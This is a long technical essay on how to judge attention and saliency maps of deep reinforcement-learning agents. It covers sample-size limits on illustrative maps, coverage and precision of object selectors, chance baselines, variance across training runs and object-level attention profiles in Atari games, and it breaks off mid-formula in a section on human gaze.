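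*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that researchers still typically take one trained or half-trained agent, draw maps for a few states and actions, and inspect them by eye. The paper found only two earlier studies that had moved towards systematic measurement.

### How much three pictures can show

Suppose the claim is that the selected set contains every relevant cell, and suppose that all three published maps are successes. (This is generous, because neither description of the forward step mentions the agent's own cell, which is also relevant.) If the selector fails in a share p of planning steps, then n randomly drawn maps are all successes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that remains compatible with this result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that would produce it only 5 per cent of the time:

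(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 3, p is 0.63. A selector that missed a relevant cell in 63 per cent of planning steps would still produce three good maps in a row about one time in twenty.

| Random maps, all successes | Highest compatible failure rate | Approximation 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

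The approximation in the last column is the "rule of three", which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Medical researchers use the rule when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it only for samples larger than 30. For three maps it gives 100 per cent, which is unhelpful.

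The 95 per cent confidence level is a convention. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* favours a formula that lets researchers choose another level. For three maps, the limit is 54 per cent at 90 per cent confidence and 78 per cent at 99 per cent.

All these figures assume independent random draws, but the published maps were not drawn that way. Zhao and colleagues chose the small k for clarity and the head for its performance, and they offer the maps as illustrations. If someone looks through 100 maps and publishes the three clearest, all three can be perfect even if the selector fails in the other 97. The formula does not give even the weak limit of 63 per cent for maps chosen this way.

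A larger sample can fall short too. Three hundred maps from a single game all show nearly the same layout, so they contain much less information than 300 maps from different games. A low overall failure rate can also hide a higher one in the cases that matter most. If only 30 of the 300 maps show a forward step with lava ahead, the failure rate in those steps could still be 9.5 per cent even if none of the 30 shows a failure.

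The reader must also be able to recognise when a map shows a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads a report of no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The same question applies to maps, because if a reader can find a reason for any highlighted cell, every map counts as a success and drawing more of them won't help.

### What one picture can settle

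Researchers can easily find successes by selecting pictures carefully, but a counterexample counts however it was chosen. Zhao and colleagues wrote of their design that "only essential objects for the purpose of planning participate" in a simulated transition. In the left-turn map, the goal has a non-zero weight, although the turn neither changes it nor depends on it. This map alone refutes the strict version of the claim for the agent with k = 2 if "essential" means relevant to that transition, but not if it means relevant to the whole game, because the goal is then essential.

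Pictures can also reveal gross faults. Some of the partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents that Greydanus and colleagues studied kept running into ghosts, and their maps highlighted corridors but not the ghosts or Pac-Man. The researchers then looked at the rewards and noticed that an agent caught by a ghost received zero reward and no direct penalty. Anyone can check this without the map. In Enduro, the map of a weak agent highlighted distant mountains when the agent should have been avoiding the car in front.

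People without training can use such pictures. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two agents that played Breakout almost identically, although one relied on the hint pixels at the top of the screen. The number of students who judged the normal agent's strategy more robust rose from 11 after the plain videos to 18 after the same videos with saliency maps. Some of this improvement may come from watching twice, because everyone saw the plain videos first, and eight students still preferred the agent that relied on the hints. But 21 students could tell from the maps that the hint pixels were that agent's main source of information.

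A map can also narrow down the explanations for an agent's behaviour. Before Greydanus and colleagues made maps of their Space Invaders agent, they could not tell whether it aimed at single aliens or sprayed shots at dense groups. The maps highlighted one alien shortly before the agent shot at it, which favours the first explanation and gives researchers a specific hypothesis to test.

### Turning a caption into a claim that could be false

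Atrey and colleagues propose that such claims state that a set of concepts is salient, that this implies the agent has learned a certain representation, and that this representation results in a certain behaviour. A claim about the forward step could then read "the lava cell ahead is highlighted, so the agent has learned that stepping into lava ends the episode, and therefore it turns away". The map supports only the first of these three statements, that the lava cell is highlighted.

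For selection maps, a testable claim should also say which planning steps it covers, how often the pattern should appear, and what result would count against it. Here are some of the readings above, rewritten in that way:

| Reading | Testable claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent considers the lava it faces before stepping forward | When the action is "forward" and lava lies directly ahead, the drawn head selects the lava cell in at least 95% of planning steps | A miss rate clearly above 5% |
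| The agent considers that cell because it will change | For "forward", the selector picks the cell ahead as often when it holds floor as when it holds lava | Clearly fewer picks when it holds floor |
| Attention to other cells during turns is random | During turns, the selector picks the goal no more often than an average cell other than the agent's own | The goal appears clearly more often |
| The Pong agent executes a fixed series of actions | The agent makes the same moves after someone shifts the ball | Its moves follow the ball |

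The first claim specifies "the drawn head" because the odds of selecting the lava cell by chance depend on how many cells are selected. For one head, a random choice of two to four cells out of 64 would include the lava cell only 3 to 6 per cent of the time, so a rate of 95 per cent would be impressive. If eight heads each made their own picks and selected 32 different cells between them, a random choice of 32 cells would include it half the time.

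Counting what the selector picks is enough to test the first three claims. Testing the Pong claim requires changing the game, as would testing a claim that the Conscious Planning agent uses the lava cell. For example, one could replace the lava with floor and check whether this changes the model's prediction about whether the episode ends.

A researcher can test the first claim quickly. If the true miss rate were 5 per cent, the chance that 59 random maps would all include the lava cell would be slightly less than 5 per cent, so 59 maps without a miss would be good evidence that the rate is lower. The researcher should fix the threshold and the sample size in advance, and draw new maps for the test, because the claim came from the published forward-step map and that map can't also be evidence for it.

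## Counting how often the relevant objects are selected

Besides the three maps, Zhao and colleagues counted how often the Conscious Planning agent selects the relevant objects. This count is the most direct evidence that the selector picks the right cells, but its strength depends on how many cells the agent selected in total, which they do not report.

### Coverage and precision

Let S be the selected set in one planning step and R the relevant set. Then

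coverage = |S ∩ R| / |R| and precision = |S ∩ R| / |S|,

where S ∩ R contains the objects that belong to both sets and the bars count the members of a set. Machine-learning papers usually call coverage "recall".

When the agent steps forward onto free floor, the relevant cells are its own and the one ahead. If the selector picks the agent's own cell, the goal and two floor cells elsewhere, coverage is 1/2 and precision is 1/4. If it also picks the cell ahead, coverage rises to 1 and precision to 2/5. A selector can always reach full coverage by picking every cell in the grid, but here that would lower precision to 2/64, or about 3 per cent.

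In *Learning Local Causal World Models with State Space Models and Attention*, Petri, Asprino and Gangemi (2025) trained a network to predict the next frame of a simplified Pong and to learn which objects influence which. They then counted how many of the learned links they would have to add or remove to match the true ones. With a penalty on the number of links, the average was 1.41. Without the penalty, the network linked every object to every other, so it covered all the true links, but the average rose to 16.40. Its prediction error was only about a fifth higher than with the penalty.

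Coverage is also undefined when no object is relevant. For example, if the agent considers stepping off the edge of the grid and would stay where it is, nothing changes, so R is empty and the formula divides by zero. Researchers have to leave such steps out, so coverage can't show what a selector does in these cases.

### The count for the Conscious Planning agent

Zhao and colleagues report that coverage was "almost perfect very early on during training" for k = 4, 8 and 16, in both familiar and unfamiliar layouts. They left out the curves because all of them would lie on y = 1, apart from minor fluctuations in the shaded bands. The three published maps show a different agent, with k = 2, which the statement does not cover.

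Neither the 2021 paper nor the thesis gives the size of the selected set, its precision or the chance level. The size matters because the selected set may be much larger than k. In the caption to their maps, Zhao and colleagues write that the selection would be good enough if all heads "cumulatively" covered the objects of interest, which suggests that the coverage count pools the heads. If it does, the selected set could in principle include the whole grid even at k = 4. It is also unclear whether the count includes the later planning steps of a search, where the selector works on predicted states.

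The coverage count presumably uses the same rule for relevance as a neighbouring analysis of prediction errors, in which a cell counts if it changes or if it affects the reward or the end of the episode. Zhao adds that dynamic programming, which computes the best course of action from the true rules of the game, helped sort the cells. The rule as stated needs only the true outcome of one step, so it isn't clear what dynamic programming contributed.

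The analysis of prediction errors offers some indirect support. For each transition, the researchers calculated

relative error = mean |ŝ′ − s′| / mean |s′|,

where s′ is the encoding of the true next state and ŝ′ is the model's prediction. Dividing by the mean size of s′ makes training runs comparable, because each run's encoder produces numbers on its own scale. They then split the error into a part for relevant cells and a part for irrelevant ones. On familiar grids, the error for irrelevant cells settled very quickly, while the model went on learning to predict the relevant ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the selector learns to ignore what is irrelevant.

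Irrelevant cells stay the same by definition, so the right prediction is to copy them. A model that copied the entire grid would get these cells right whatever its selector picked.

A low error on the relevant cells is better evidence, though it doesn't require the selector to pick all of them either. When the agent steps onto floor, a slot containing only the agent's own cell can convey where the agent is and which way it faces. The integrator forms a query from every cell, including the cell's position, so it could work out which cell lies ahead and place the agent there. But information about lava can reach the predictor of endings only through the selector, so accuracy at predicting endings would be a more useful check than accuracy at predicting the grid. Zhao and colleagues say that accuracy for rewards and endings did not differ significantly between bottleneck sizes, which we'd expect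 if every version selected the lava or if every version missed it equally often.

Prediction error is a loose guide to selection in other models too. *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) compared two networks that predict how objects will move. One is penalized for each link between objects, and the other is an ordinary Transformer, a network built from layers of attention. In the table, "wrong links" are missing or extra links, and the errors are comparable only within a row.

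| Test | Prediction error, with penalty | Prediction error, Transformer | Wrong links, with penalty | Wrong links, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 8.60 | 8.83 | 1.51 | 6.37 |
| Physics simulation | 246.6 | 265.5 | 1.17 | 6.29 |
| Real traffic | 0.52 | 0.51 | 6.84 | 10.6 |

In Pong, the Transformer predicted almost as well with four times as many wrong links. In traffic, it predicted slightly better, also with more wrong links, but the "true" links there are human judgements that Lei and colleagues call subjective. They helped the Transformer by choosing the attention threshold that gave it the fewest wrong links, which requires knowing the correct links.

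### What a random selection would score

If someone draws m of the 64 cells at random, each relevant cell has a probability of m/64 of being among them, so average coverage is m/64. When two cells are relevant, the probability of getting both is

m/64 × (m − 1)/63.

| Cells selected | Average coverage by chance | Chance of including both relevant cells | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|---|
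| 4 | 6.25% | 0.3% | 50% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 1.4% | 25% |
| 16 | 25% | 6.0% | 12.5% |
| 32 | 50% | 25% | 6.25% |
| 64 | 100% | 100% | 3.1% |

The last column assumes that two cells are relevant and both are selected. A random selection of any size has an average precision of 2/64, or 3.1 per cent, so when all 64 cells are selected, the best possible precision equals chance.

With k = 4 and a single head, the selected set has between 4 and 16 cells, so near-perfect coverage would be at least four times the chance level, too high to be explained by luck. With eight heads that pick independently, the set could have from 4 to 64 cells, and near the upper end the same coverage would mean almost nothing. The average number of distinct cells selected per planning step would determine which row of the table applies.

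Researchers who look for rare links between objects have run into the same problem. In the three environments of *ELDEN* (2023), a paper on how agents explore, at most 3 per cent of the labels for pairs of objects indicate a real dependency. A detector that always answered "no dependency" would be right at least 97 per cent of the time. The paper therefore uses two other scores. The F1 score combines coverage C and precision P:

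F1 = 2PC / (P + C).

In the lava grid, a selector that always includes both relevant cells would have an F1 score of 0.67 with 4 cells selected, 0.22 with 16, and 0.06 with all 64. The other metric, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen real dependency gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A random detector gets 0.5. For a top-k selector, researchers could calculate ROC-AUC from the scores before the top k are chosen, so it wouldn't depend on k.

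Soft attention needs a similar correction because it gives every object some weight. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) examines driving agents whose input consists of 280 vectors, 200 of which describe the road. The road received over half of the attention but makes up 71 per cent of the input. Dividing its share of attention by its share of the input gives 0.73, compared with 1 if attention were spread evenly. The planned route scored 4.56 and the agent's own vehicle 2.78. Without this correction, the agent would appear to attend mainly to the road.

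### How an average can hide a failure

Even with a chance level, a single average can mislead. Suppose the agent considers "turn left", "turn right" and "forward" equally often, and every forward step is either onto free floor or into lava. A turn has one relevant cell and a forward step has two. Here is how some simple selectors would score:

| Selector | Coverage, turns | Coverage, forward | Average coverage | Average precision |
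|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own cell only | 100% | 50% | 83% | 100% |
| Own cell and cell ahead | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Four random cells | 6.25% | 6.25% | 6.25% | 2.1% |
| All 64 cells | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.1% |

The selector in the first row scores 83 per cent, far above chance, with perfect precision. But it never selects the cell ahead, so the predictor of endings could never tell lava from floor. Splitting the results by action makes this omission obvious.

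Rarer failures are harder to spot. If coverage falls short by d on a fraction f of planning steps, the average drops by only f × d. Suppose 2 per cent of planning steps are forward steps into lava, and on those steps the selector always picks the agent's own cell but misses the lava. Then d is 0.5 and the average is 99 per cent. On a plot that runs from 0 to 1, that curve would be almost indistinguishable from the line y = 1.

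Only an average of exactly 100 per cent guarantees that no group falls short. The Conscious Planning result is almost 100 per cent, so a group could still do so. Separate figures for turns, steps onto floor and steps into lava would show whether the small remaining error is spread evenly or concentrated where it could kill the agent.

This happened with real measurements of a driving model. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, analysed more than 80,000 simulated scenes with PlanT 2.0, which learned to drive by imitating a rule-based driver. PlanT 2.0 has soft attention and no selector, so they had to construct a selected set. They ranked the surrounding objects by attention, found the first one whose score exceeded the next by more than a chosen factor, and counted it and every object ranked above it as selected. They counted an object as relevant if removing it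 clearly changed the planned speed or path. The table shows results for the attention method with the highest coverage, which adds up the weights from all layers and heads.

| Scene | Coverage, one relevant object | Coverage, two relevant objects | Precision, one object selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single lane, straight | 98.3% | No such scenes | 27.9% |
| Several lanes, straight | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
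| Single lane, intersection | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Several lanes, intersection | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

Attention is a less reliable guide to relevance than the 98.3 per cent figure alone suggests. When two objects matter, coverage is close to 50 per cent, about what a method would score if it always found one and missed the other. In one example from Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, two slow vehicles block both lanes and attention selects only the one in the agent's own lane. In another, it selects a vehicle leaving the intersection and misses the one crossing the agent's path.

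The coverage and precision figures also come from different cut-off factors, 1.1 and 2.0, each chosen because it gave the best result for that measure, and no single setting achieved both. The coverage figures leave out scenes with no relevant object, so if a method always selects the vehicle ahead, this lowers only its precision.

This kind of breakdown is also practical for more complicated agents. *VLA-Trace* (2026) studies robot-control models that take in images and language. It computes attention scores separately for each phase of a task and each type of region, such as the robot or the objects it has to handle, and includes pictures to complement the scores.

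### Comparing the selector with a fixed rule

In the earlier table, a rule that always picks the agent's own cell and the cell ahead has full coverage without any training. Its average precision of 67 per cent would be hard for a top-k selector with k = 4 to match, because the selector must pick at least four cells. For turns, the selector's precision can't exceed 25 per cent. So although beating chance in the lava grid shows that the selector has learned something, it may have learned only to pick the agent's cell and the one in front of it.

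That would still be an achievement for a network given no definition of an agent or a cell ahead, and it would be all the selector needs for this game. But it would not support the broader claim that the selector identifies which objects matter in a given situation.

Silver, Chitnis and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Object Importance in Large Problem Instances*, included both kinds of comparison. Their system first scores every object in a planning problem with a neural network, then plans with only the high-scoring objects, and adds more if the plan fails. They compared it with random scores and with a fixed rule that starts from the objects named in the goal and gradually adds those connected to them. These are the average planning times, in seconds, for attempts that succeeded within two minutes:

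| Problem | Learned scores | Fixed rule | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 0.62 | 0.52 | 49.99 |
| Moving balls with a gripper | 0.47 | 37.63 | 56.58 |
| Transport by ferry | 7.52 | 39.66 | 43.79 |

For stacking blocks, planning with the learned scores was 80 times faster than with random ones, but the fixed rule was slightly faster than the learned scores. In the gripper problem, planning with the learned scores was 80 times faster than with the fixed rule. So the same kind of network can do equally well against random scores in two problems but improve on a simple rule in only one of them. Silver and colleagues explain that the fixed rule does badly when planning requires an object, such as the ferry, that has no direct relation to the other important ones.

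A simple rule would also struggle in traffic. Lei and colleagues point out that a vehicle far ahead may matter while a nearby one in the opposite lane does not, so choosing the nearest vehicles would give wrong answers. Of Zhao and colleagues' games, the one with the key and the chest would be the better test, because a rule that picks only the agent's cell and its destination would miss the key. Coverage measured only over the steps up to the chest would be more informative than the average over the lava grid.

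### Which objects count as relevant

These scores all depend on the rule that defines R. Zhao and colleagues define R for a single transition. Other researchers define relevance by the agent's best action, or by what a planner needs to solve the whole task. The same selection can get a very different score under those definitions.

Suppose the agent stands at the left edge of the grid, facing right. The goal is seven steps straight ahead, at the right edge, and the only lava is on the third cell ahead. The agent considers the action "forward".

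Under the single-transition rule, the agent's own cell and the next one are relevant, and the lava isn't. If the search then simulates three forward steps in a row, the lava becomes relevant in the third. A selector that leaves out the lava in the first planning step is correct under this rule.

The lava does lower the discounted reward the agent can expect. Without it, the agent reaches the goal on its seventh move, for a reward of 0.99⁶, or about 0.94. With it, the agent has to go around and needs 12 moves, for a reward of 0.99¹¹, or about 0.90. If relevance means an effect on the value of the best path, the lava is relevant from the start.

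If relevance means an effect on the best action, whether lava on the third cell ahead is relevant depends on the rest of the grid. On open floor, the agent can step forward once or twice before going around the lava, so "forward" is still one of the best first moves and the lava is irrelevant. But if lava also lines both sides of the two floor cells ahead, the lava on the third cell makes the path a dead end. It is then relevant, because the best first move is a turn, whereas without it the best first move would be "forward".

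Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, show how much this choice matters. They ask which details of a state an agent can ignore while preserving some quantity. Their example is a grid whose state has four variables: the coordinates X and Y, a colour and a counter. The agent can move, raise the colour at a cost that depends on the current colour, or raise the counter at a fixed cost.

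| What has to stay the same | Relevant variables |
|---|---|
| The optimal value of every action | X, Y, colour |
| The best action and its value | X, Y |
| The best action alone | X |

Colour appears only in the first row because it affects the cost of an action that the agent should never take. The last rule leaves the least to consider, but an agent that plans with X alone can arrive at a worse policy. Walsh and colleagues recommend the middle rule because it leaves out the most while still guaranteeing optimal planning.

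The counter is not relevant under any of the three, but the single-transition rule would count it whenever the agent considers raising it, because it changes. Unlike the others, that rule includes changes with no consequences and excludes lava that is still three moves away.

Silver and colleagues call a set of objects sufficient if a planner given only those objects finds a plan that works in the full problem. A set is insufficient if it leaves out the key to a locked door, so that the planner finds no plan, or an obstacle, so that the plan fails in the full problem. To find a small sufficient set, they start with all the objects and remove them one at a time, putting an object back if the remaining set is insufficient.

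Whether the set must include the lava on the third cell depends on what removing a cell means. If the planner treats the missing cell as floor, it will plan a route through the lava, so the cell has to be in the set. But in Silver and colleagues' definition, a planner can't take any action that involves a removed object. If the cell itself is the object, the planner can't step on it, so leaving it out does no harm. The set must then contain the floor cells along a safe route.

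There may also be several such routes, and so several small sufficient sets. If the removal procedure keeps the cells of the upper route and the selector picks those of the lower one, the selector's coverage will be low even though its selection is just as good. The procedure can also stop too early. Silver and colleagues describe a task that starts with ten widgets and requires the number left to be divisible by 10. Removing any single widget makes the set insufficient, so the procedure keeps all ten, although the empty set would be sufficient.

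The single-transition rule makes sense for the Conscious Planning selector because the selector feeds a model that predicts one transition, while the value estimator can account for distant lava. But full coverage under this rule means only that the selector picks the lava once the agent considers stepping into it, not that the agent takes all dangerous lava into account.

### Uncertainty between training runs

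A million planning steps from a single trained agent can give a precise coverage figure, but only for that agent. If training happened to produce a selector that misses lava, another million steps would only confirm that this agent misses it. To find out what the training method usually produces, researchers have to train several agents from different random seeds and compare them.

For n training runs with m planning steps each, the standard error of average coverage is roughly

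√(σ²runs / n + σ²steps / (n × m)),

where σruns is the standard deviation between runs and σsteps the standard deviation between the planning steps of one run. Take 20 runs of 1,000 steps, with invented standard deviations of 5 percentage points between runs and 30 between steps. The standard error is about 1.1 points. Treating the 20,000 steps as independent would give 0.2 points, which makes the result look five times as precise as it is. Collecting more steps per run barely helps, because the first term doesn't shrink.

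Averaging over runs can hide a failure, just as averaging over actions can. If 19 agents have full coverage and one has 83 per cent because it always picks only its own cell, the average is still 99 per cent. The worst run is therefore worth reporting too.

Zhao and colleagues used 20 runs to measure their prediction errors, and presumably for the coverage count too. Even if all 20 runs were perfect, up to 14 per cent of the agents this training method produces could be faulty, at 95 per cent confidence. This figure is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), the same calculation used earlier for the three maps.

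Results can vary even more when another team builds the same design. Petri and colleagues rebuilt Lei and colleagues' network for the Pong test because the original code was not available. Their version had an average of 11.15 wrong links, compared with the 1.51 originally reported. They attribute the gap to differences in the implementation and the experiments. Training runs that share one code base can't show this kind of variation.

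### From selection to use

Full coverage means that the selector gave a non-zero weight to every relevant object in every planning step the researchers counted. This rules out one failure, in which the model predicts a safe step because the lava cell never entered a slot. The result holds only for the chosen rule of relevance, but it is still strong, and three pictures could not establish it.

The agent may still make little or no use of what it selects. Coverage counts a cell with a weight of 0.01 the same as one with a weight of 0.62, and later layers can ignore either. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez looked at scenes with perfect coverage, where attention had correctly identified every relevant object. They compared each relevant object's score with the average for the irrelevant objects in the same scene, once using attention scores and once using the measured effects of removing the objects.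 At the 95th percentile, the ratio was about ten times larger for the measured effects. Part of that gap arises because objects are defined as irrelevant when their measured effect is small. Still, attention separated the relevant objects from the rest much less sharply than the measured effects did.

A coverage count can't show whether the agent uses a selected lava cell, because the count only records what the selector picked in unaltered grids.

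## Averaging maps over many states, and testing the map methods

Most game-playing agents have no selector, and nobody has a list of which objects matter in each frame of an Atari game, so researchers can't count coverage for these agents. They can instead average saliency maps over many frames and see which objects the maps highlight most. This removes the temptation to pick one striking map. But the result depends heavily on the method used to make the maps, because averaging doesn't remove an error that all the maps share.

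### From pixels to shares

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues reduce an agent's maps to one number per object. They label the pixels that belong to each object, such as the ball, the paddle or the bricks, and then apply layer-wise relevance propagation in two stages. The first stage divides the output among the units of the last hidden layer, and the researchers keep the smallest group of units that accounts for at least 90 per cent of the output. The second stage traces each of these units back to the pixels.

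Let aₖ(x) be the relevance of unit k to the output for input x, and let bₖ(o, x) be the relevance of object o to that unit, summed over the object's pixels. The attention profile is

h(o) = (1/N) Σₓ Σₖ aₖ(x) · bₖ(o, x),

where N is the number of inputs. Take one input and two units, with relevances of 0.6 and 0.3. The first unit traces back 70 per cent to the ball and 20 per cent to the bricks, the second 10 per cent to the ball and 80 per cent to the bricks, and the rest goes to the background. The ball gets 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45 and the bricks get 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.36. As shares of the two objects' total, that is 56 and 44 per cent.

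Beylier and colleagues average over 50 inputs, which they collected from trained and untrained agents and then kept fixed. Because the inputs stay the same, any change in a share during training must come from the network's weights. The drawback is that they accept an input only if every listed object is visible and none overlap, so the profile leaves out moments when an object is missing or hidden. When they used new inputs for each measurement in Breakout, the final profiles were much the same, although some shares differed partway through training.

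### Bricks in Breakout

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four learning algorithms, all with the same network up to the last hidden layer. Two of the algorithms, DQN and QR-DQN, are value-based methods, which learn estimates of Q. The other two, A2C and PPO, are policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly.

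Early in training, all four kinds of agent shifted attention from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle, before their scores improved much. Later they diverged. The value-based agents returned to the bricks and the others did not. The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in reward,

Δr = (r_changed − r_original) / r_original,

which is 0 if nothing happens and −1 if the agent scores nothing at all. As a control, they recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover a similar number of pixels.

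| Agents | Final share on bricks | Bricks recoloured | Score display and wall recoloured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, QR-DQN | About 60% | Δr close to −1 | No measurable effect |
| A2C, PPO | About 20% | Δr close to 0 | No measurable effect |

The recolouring is an intervention, so it supports a claim about use: the value-based agents depend on how the bricks look. The control makes it unlikely that they fail at any unfamiliar picture. Scores alone would not have revealed the difference, because QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all reached about 400 points on the normal game. (DQN reached about 200.)

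The table also shows that a share of 20 per cent can occur without any dependence on an object's colour, something no one could have learned from the profile.

The algorithms fall into two groups that differ in many ways, so the match between high shares and fragility could be a coincidence. A follow-up experiment by Beylier and colleagues makes this less likely. DQN and QR-DQN train repeatedly on past moves stored in a replay buffer, and the experiment varied the buffer's size from 100 to a million moves. Large buffers raised the share on bricks from about 25 to about 60 per cent. DQN agents with small buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks, so share and fragility rose together within a single algorithm. The link was weaker for QR-DQN, and each setting had only three agents.

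### How far apart the groups are

To check whether the four algorithms produce different profiles in general, Beylier and colleagues used a rank test called ANOSIM. It computes the distance between every pair of profiles, ranks the distances from smallest to largest, and compares the average rank of pairs from different groups with that of pairs from the same group:

R = (mean rank between groups − mean rank within groups) / (M/2),

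where M is the number of pairs. R is 1 if every distance within a group is smaller than every distance between groups, and about 0 if the grouping makes no difference.

| Game | Groups | Profiles | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Four algorithms | 40 | 0.80 |
| Breakout | Four algorithms | 40 | 0.90 |
| Space Invaders | Four algorithms | 40 | 0.88 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Four algorithms | 40 | 0.93 |
| Pong with two balls | Two reward rules | 100 | 0.97 |

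These values are high, but R depends only on ranks, so groups that differ by a tiny, consistent amount would score as high as groups that have nothing in common.

The p-value comes from shuffling the group labels 99 times and counting how many shuffles, b, give an R at least as large as the real one. Then p = (b + 1)/(99 + 1), so its minimum is 0.01. The paper's text gives this minimum for all five tests, but its figure captions give "p < 0.01", which is impossible with 99 shuffles. With 999 shuffles, the minimum would be 0.001. The separation is so clear that more shuffles would probably only strengthen the result.

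An "algorithm" in these tests includes its settings. The buffer experiment shows that changing the settings can shift the brick share as much as changing the algorithm, so the test doesn't show that value-based learning itself leads agents to watch bricks.

### Two balls and four buttons

Beylier and colleagues built their own Pong game in three versions to study the effect of rewards. The first has only the usual Pong ball. The second adds a ball that bounces without affecting the reward, and the third adds a ball that gives the agent +1 for each hit and −1 for each miss. The researchers trained 50 A2C agents on each version.

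Agents for whom the second ball was worthless gave most of their attention to the first ball but some to the second. Agents who earned points from the second ball gave it more attention than the first. The researchers then put 20 agents from each version through 100 trials in which an agent could reach only one ball. Agents mostly went for the ball with the larger share of attention. Training new agents with the ball colours swapped did not change the pattern of attention, so the colours don't explain it.

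Agents prefer the rewarded ball, as one would predict from the reward rule alone. Their behavior toward the worthless ball is more informative. The profiles suggested that agents had not learned to ignore it, and in the trials these agents did sometimes go after it.

The opponent in this game is a simple program that always keeps its paddle level with the first ball. An agent could therefore read the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, and if it does, it may split its attention between the ball and the paddle. The ball's share of attention would then understate how much the agent relies on the ball's position. Beylier and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, and the profile can't rule it out.

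Their last case study uses a simulated arm with 26 muscles. A screen shows a colour, and the arm has four seconds to press the button of the same colour. The agent receives a picture of the scene and proprioception, the sense of where its joints are. Agents gave more attention to proprioception than to vision, and the researchers suspected that the agents had memorised where the buttons were. They trained ten more agents on a version in which the buttons shifted randomly by 10 centimetres. After 50 million steps, these agents gave the buttons significantly more attention than the ten agents with fixed buttons (p = 0.009, a difference of 1.31 standard deviations).

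The paper calls this a paired t-test, but the numbers fit a test of two independent groups. The conclusion holds under either test. For ten agents in each group, t = 1.31 × √5 ≈ 2.93, which gives p ≈ 0.009. A paired test would have given p ≈ 0.003.

A bigger difficulty is that the agents with moving buttons had barely learned the task, scoring −4.5 on average against 76.4 for the others. The comparison is therefore between skilled agents and poor ones, and the poor ones may look at the buttons more because they are still struggling. A more direct test would be to move the buttons for an agent trained on fixed ones and see whether it presses where a button used to be.

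### Do other map methods agree?

Saliency methods often disagree, so Beylier and colleagues repeated parts of their work using gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over several noisy copies of the input) and the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues.

| Finding | Result with the other methods |
|---|---|
| DQN and QR-DQN favour the bricks | Held with all three |
| A2C and PPO give the bricks little attention | SmoothGrad gave the bricks more weight than the other methods did |
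| The favoured ball depends on the reward rule | Held with all three, less distinctly |
| Moving buttons get more attention | Tried with gradients only: higher on average, but the t-test was inconclusive |

This is more reassuring for comparisons between agents than for the size of any single share. In the custom Pong game, the three alternatives placed over 60 per cent of their relevance on the background, which a profile that lists only objects omits. Some of this loss comes from low resolution. Greydanus and colleagues computed their score only at every fifth pixel and stretched the result to full size, so the bright area for a small ball will extend past the ball's edges. Beylier and colleagues suspect that, similarly, some of the paddle's relevance is assigned to the on-screen score when the agent's paddle is near the top wall.

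The replications also measure something slightly different, because for all three alternatives the researchers computed the effect on the last hidden layer and left out the output layer that turns it into an action. An object that changes the hidden layer a lot but doesn't change the choice of action would still get a large share.

### Shares and coverage

A perfect selector scores 100 per cent on coverage, but there is no correct value for an object's share of attention. If bricks get 60 per cent of an agent's attention, we can't tell whether that is too much without an experiment that changes the bricks.

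The difference matters most for objects that are small or rarely important. Suppose we average over 50 states of the lava grid, and the agent faces lava in two of them. The lava ahead gets half of the attention in those two states and none in the others, so its average share is 2 per cent. An agent that ignored the lava would die in both states, and a coverage count would record both misses. On a chart of average shares, though, the difference between 2 per cent and zero would be easy to overlook.

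An object's size also distorts its share of attention. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in their Pong game, it received substantially more attention even before training. An untrained agent has learned nothing about the ball, so the extra attention reflects the method and the picture. Comparing the same object across agents, using the same inputs, is therefore safer than comparing a wall of bricks with a ball inside one agent. Changing the ball's speed is a cleaner test because it leaves the objects' appearance unchanged. With a faster ball, the agents gave more attention to their own paddle, which makes sense if they had less time to get it into place.

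Shares also have to add up to 100 per cent, so one object's share can rise just because another object's relevance falls. If the bricks' relevance falls from 6 to 2 while the ball's stays at 2, the ball's share rises from 25 to 50 per cent. This could partly explain the early shift from bricks to ball in Breakout.

Some researchers score maps against a right answer. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) checks whether agents' maps highlight the task-relevant pixels in five control tasks with distracting changes to the picture. Its training method reaches an F1 score of 0.57, against 0.46 for each of two earlier methods. Unlike a share, an F1 score can show that a map is wrong, but it still measures relevance as people define it.

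### Comparing maps with human gaze

Before object-level profiles, researchers could judge an agent's maps by comparing them with where people look. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) made this comparison for PPO agents on six Atari games. Because agents get into situations that expert players avoid, the researchers trained a separate network on eye-tracking data to predict where an expert would look in any frame. They then compared its predictions with the agents' blur maps on 100 frames per game.

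Their main measure was the correlation between the two maps, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for unrelated maps. They added a second measure that penalises the agent only for missing places where people look:

KL = Σ Q log(Q / P),

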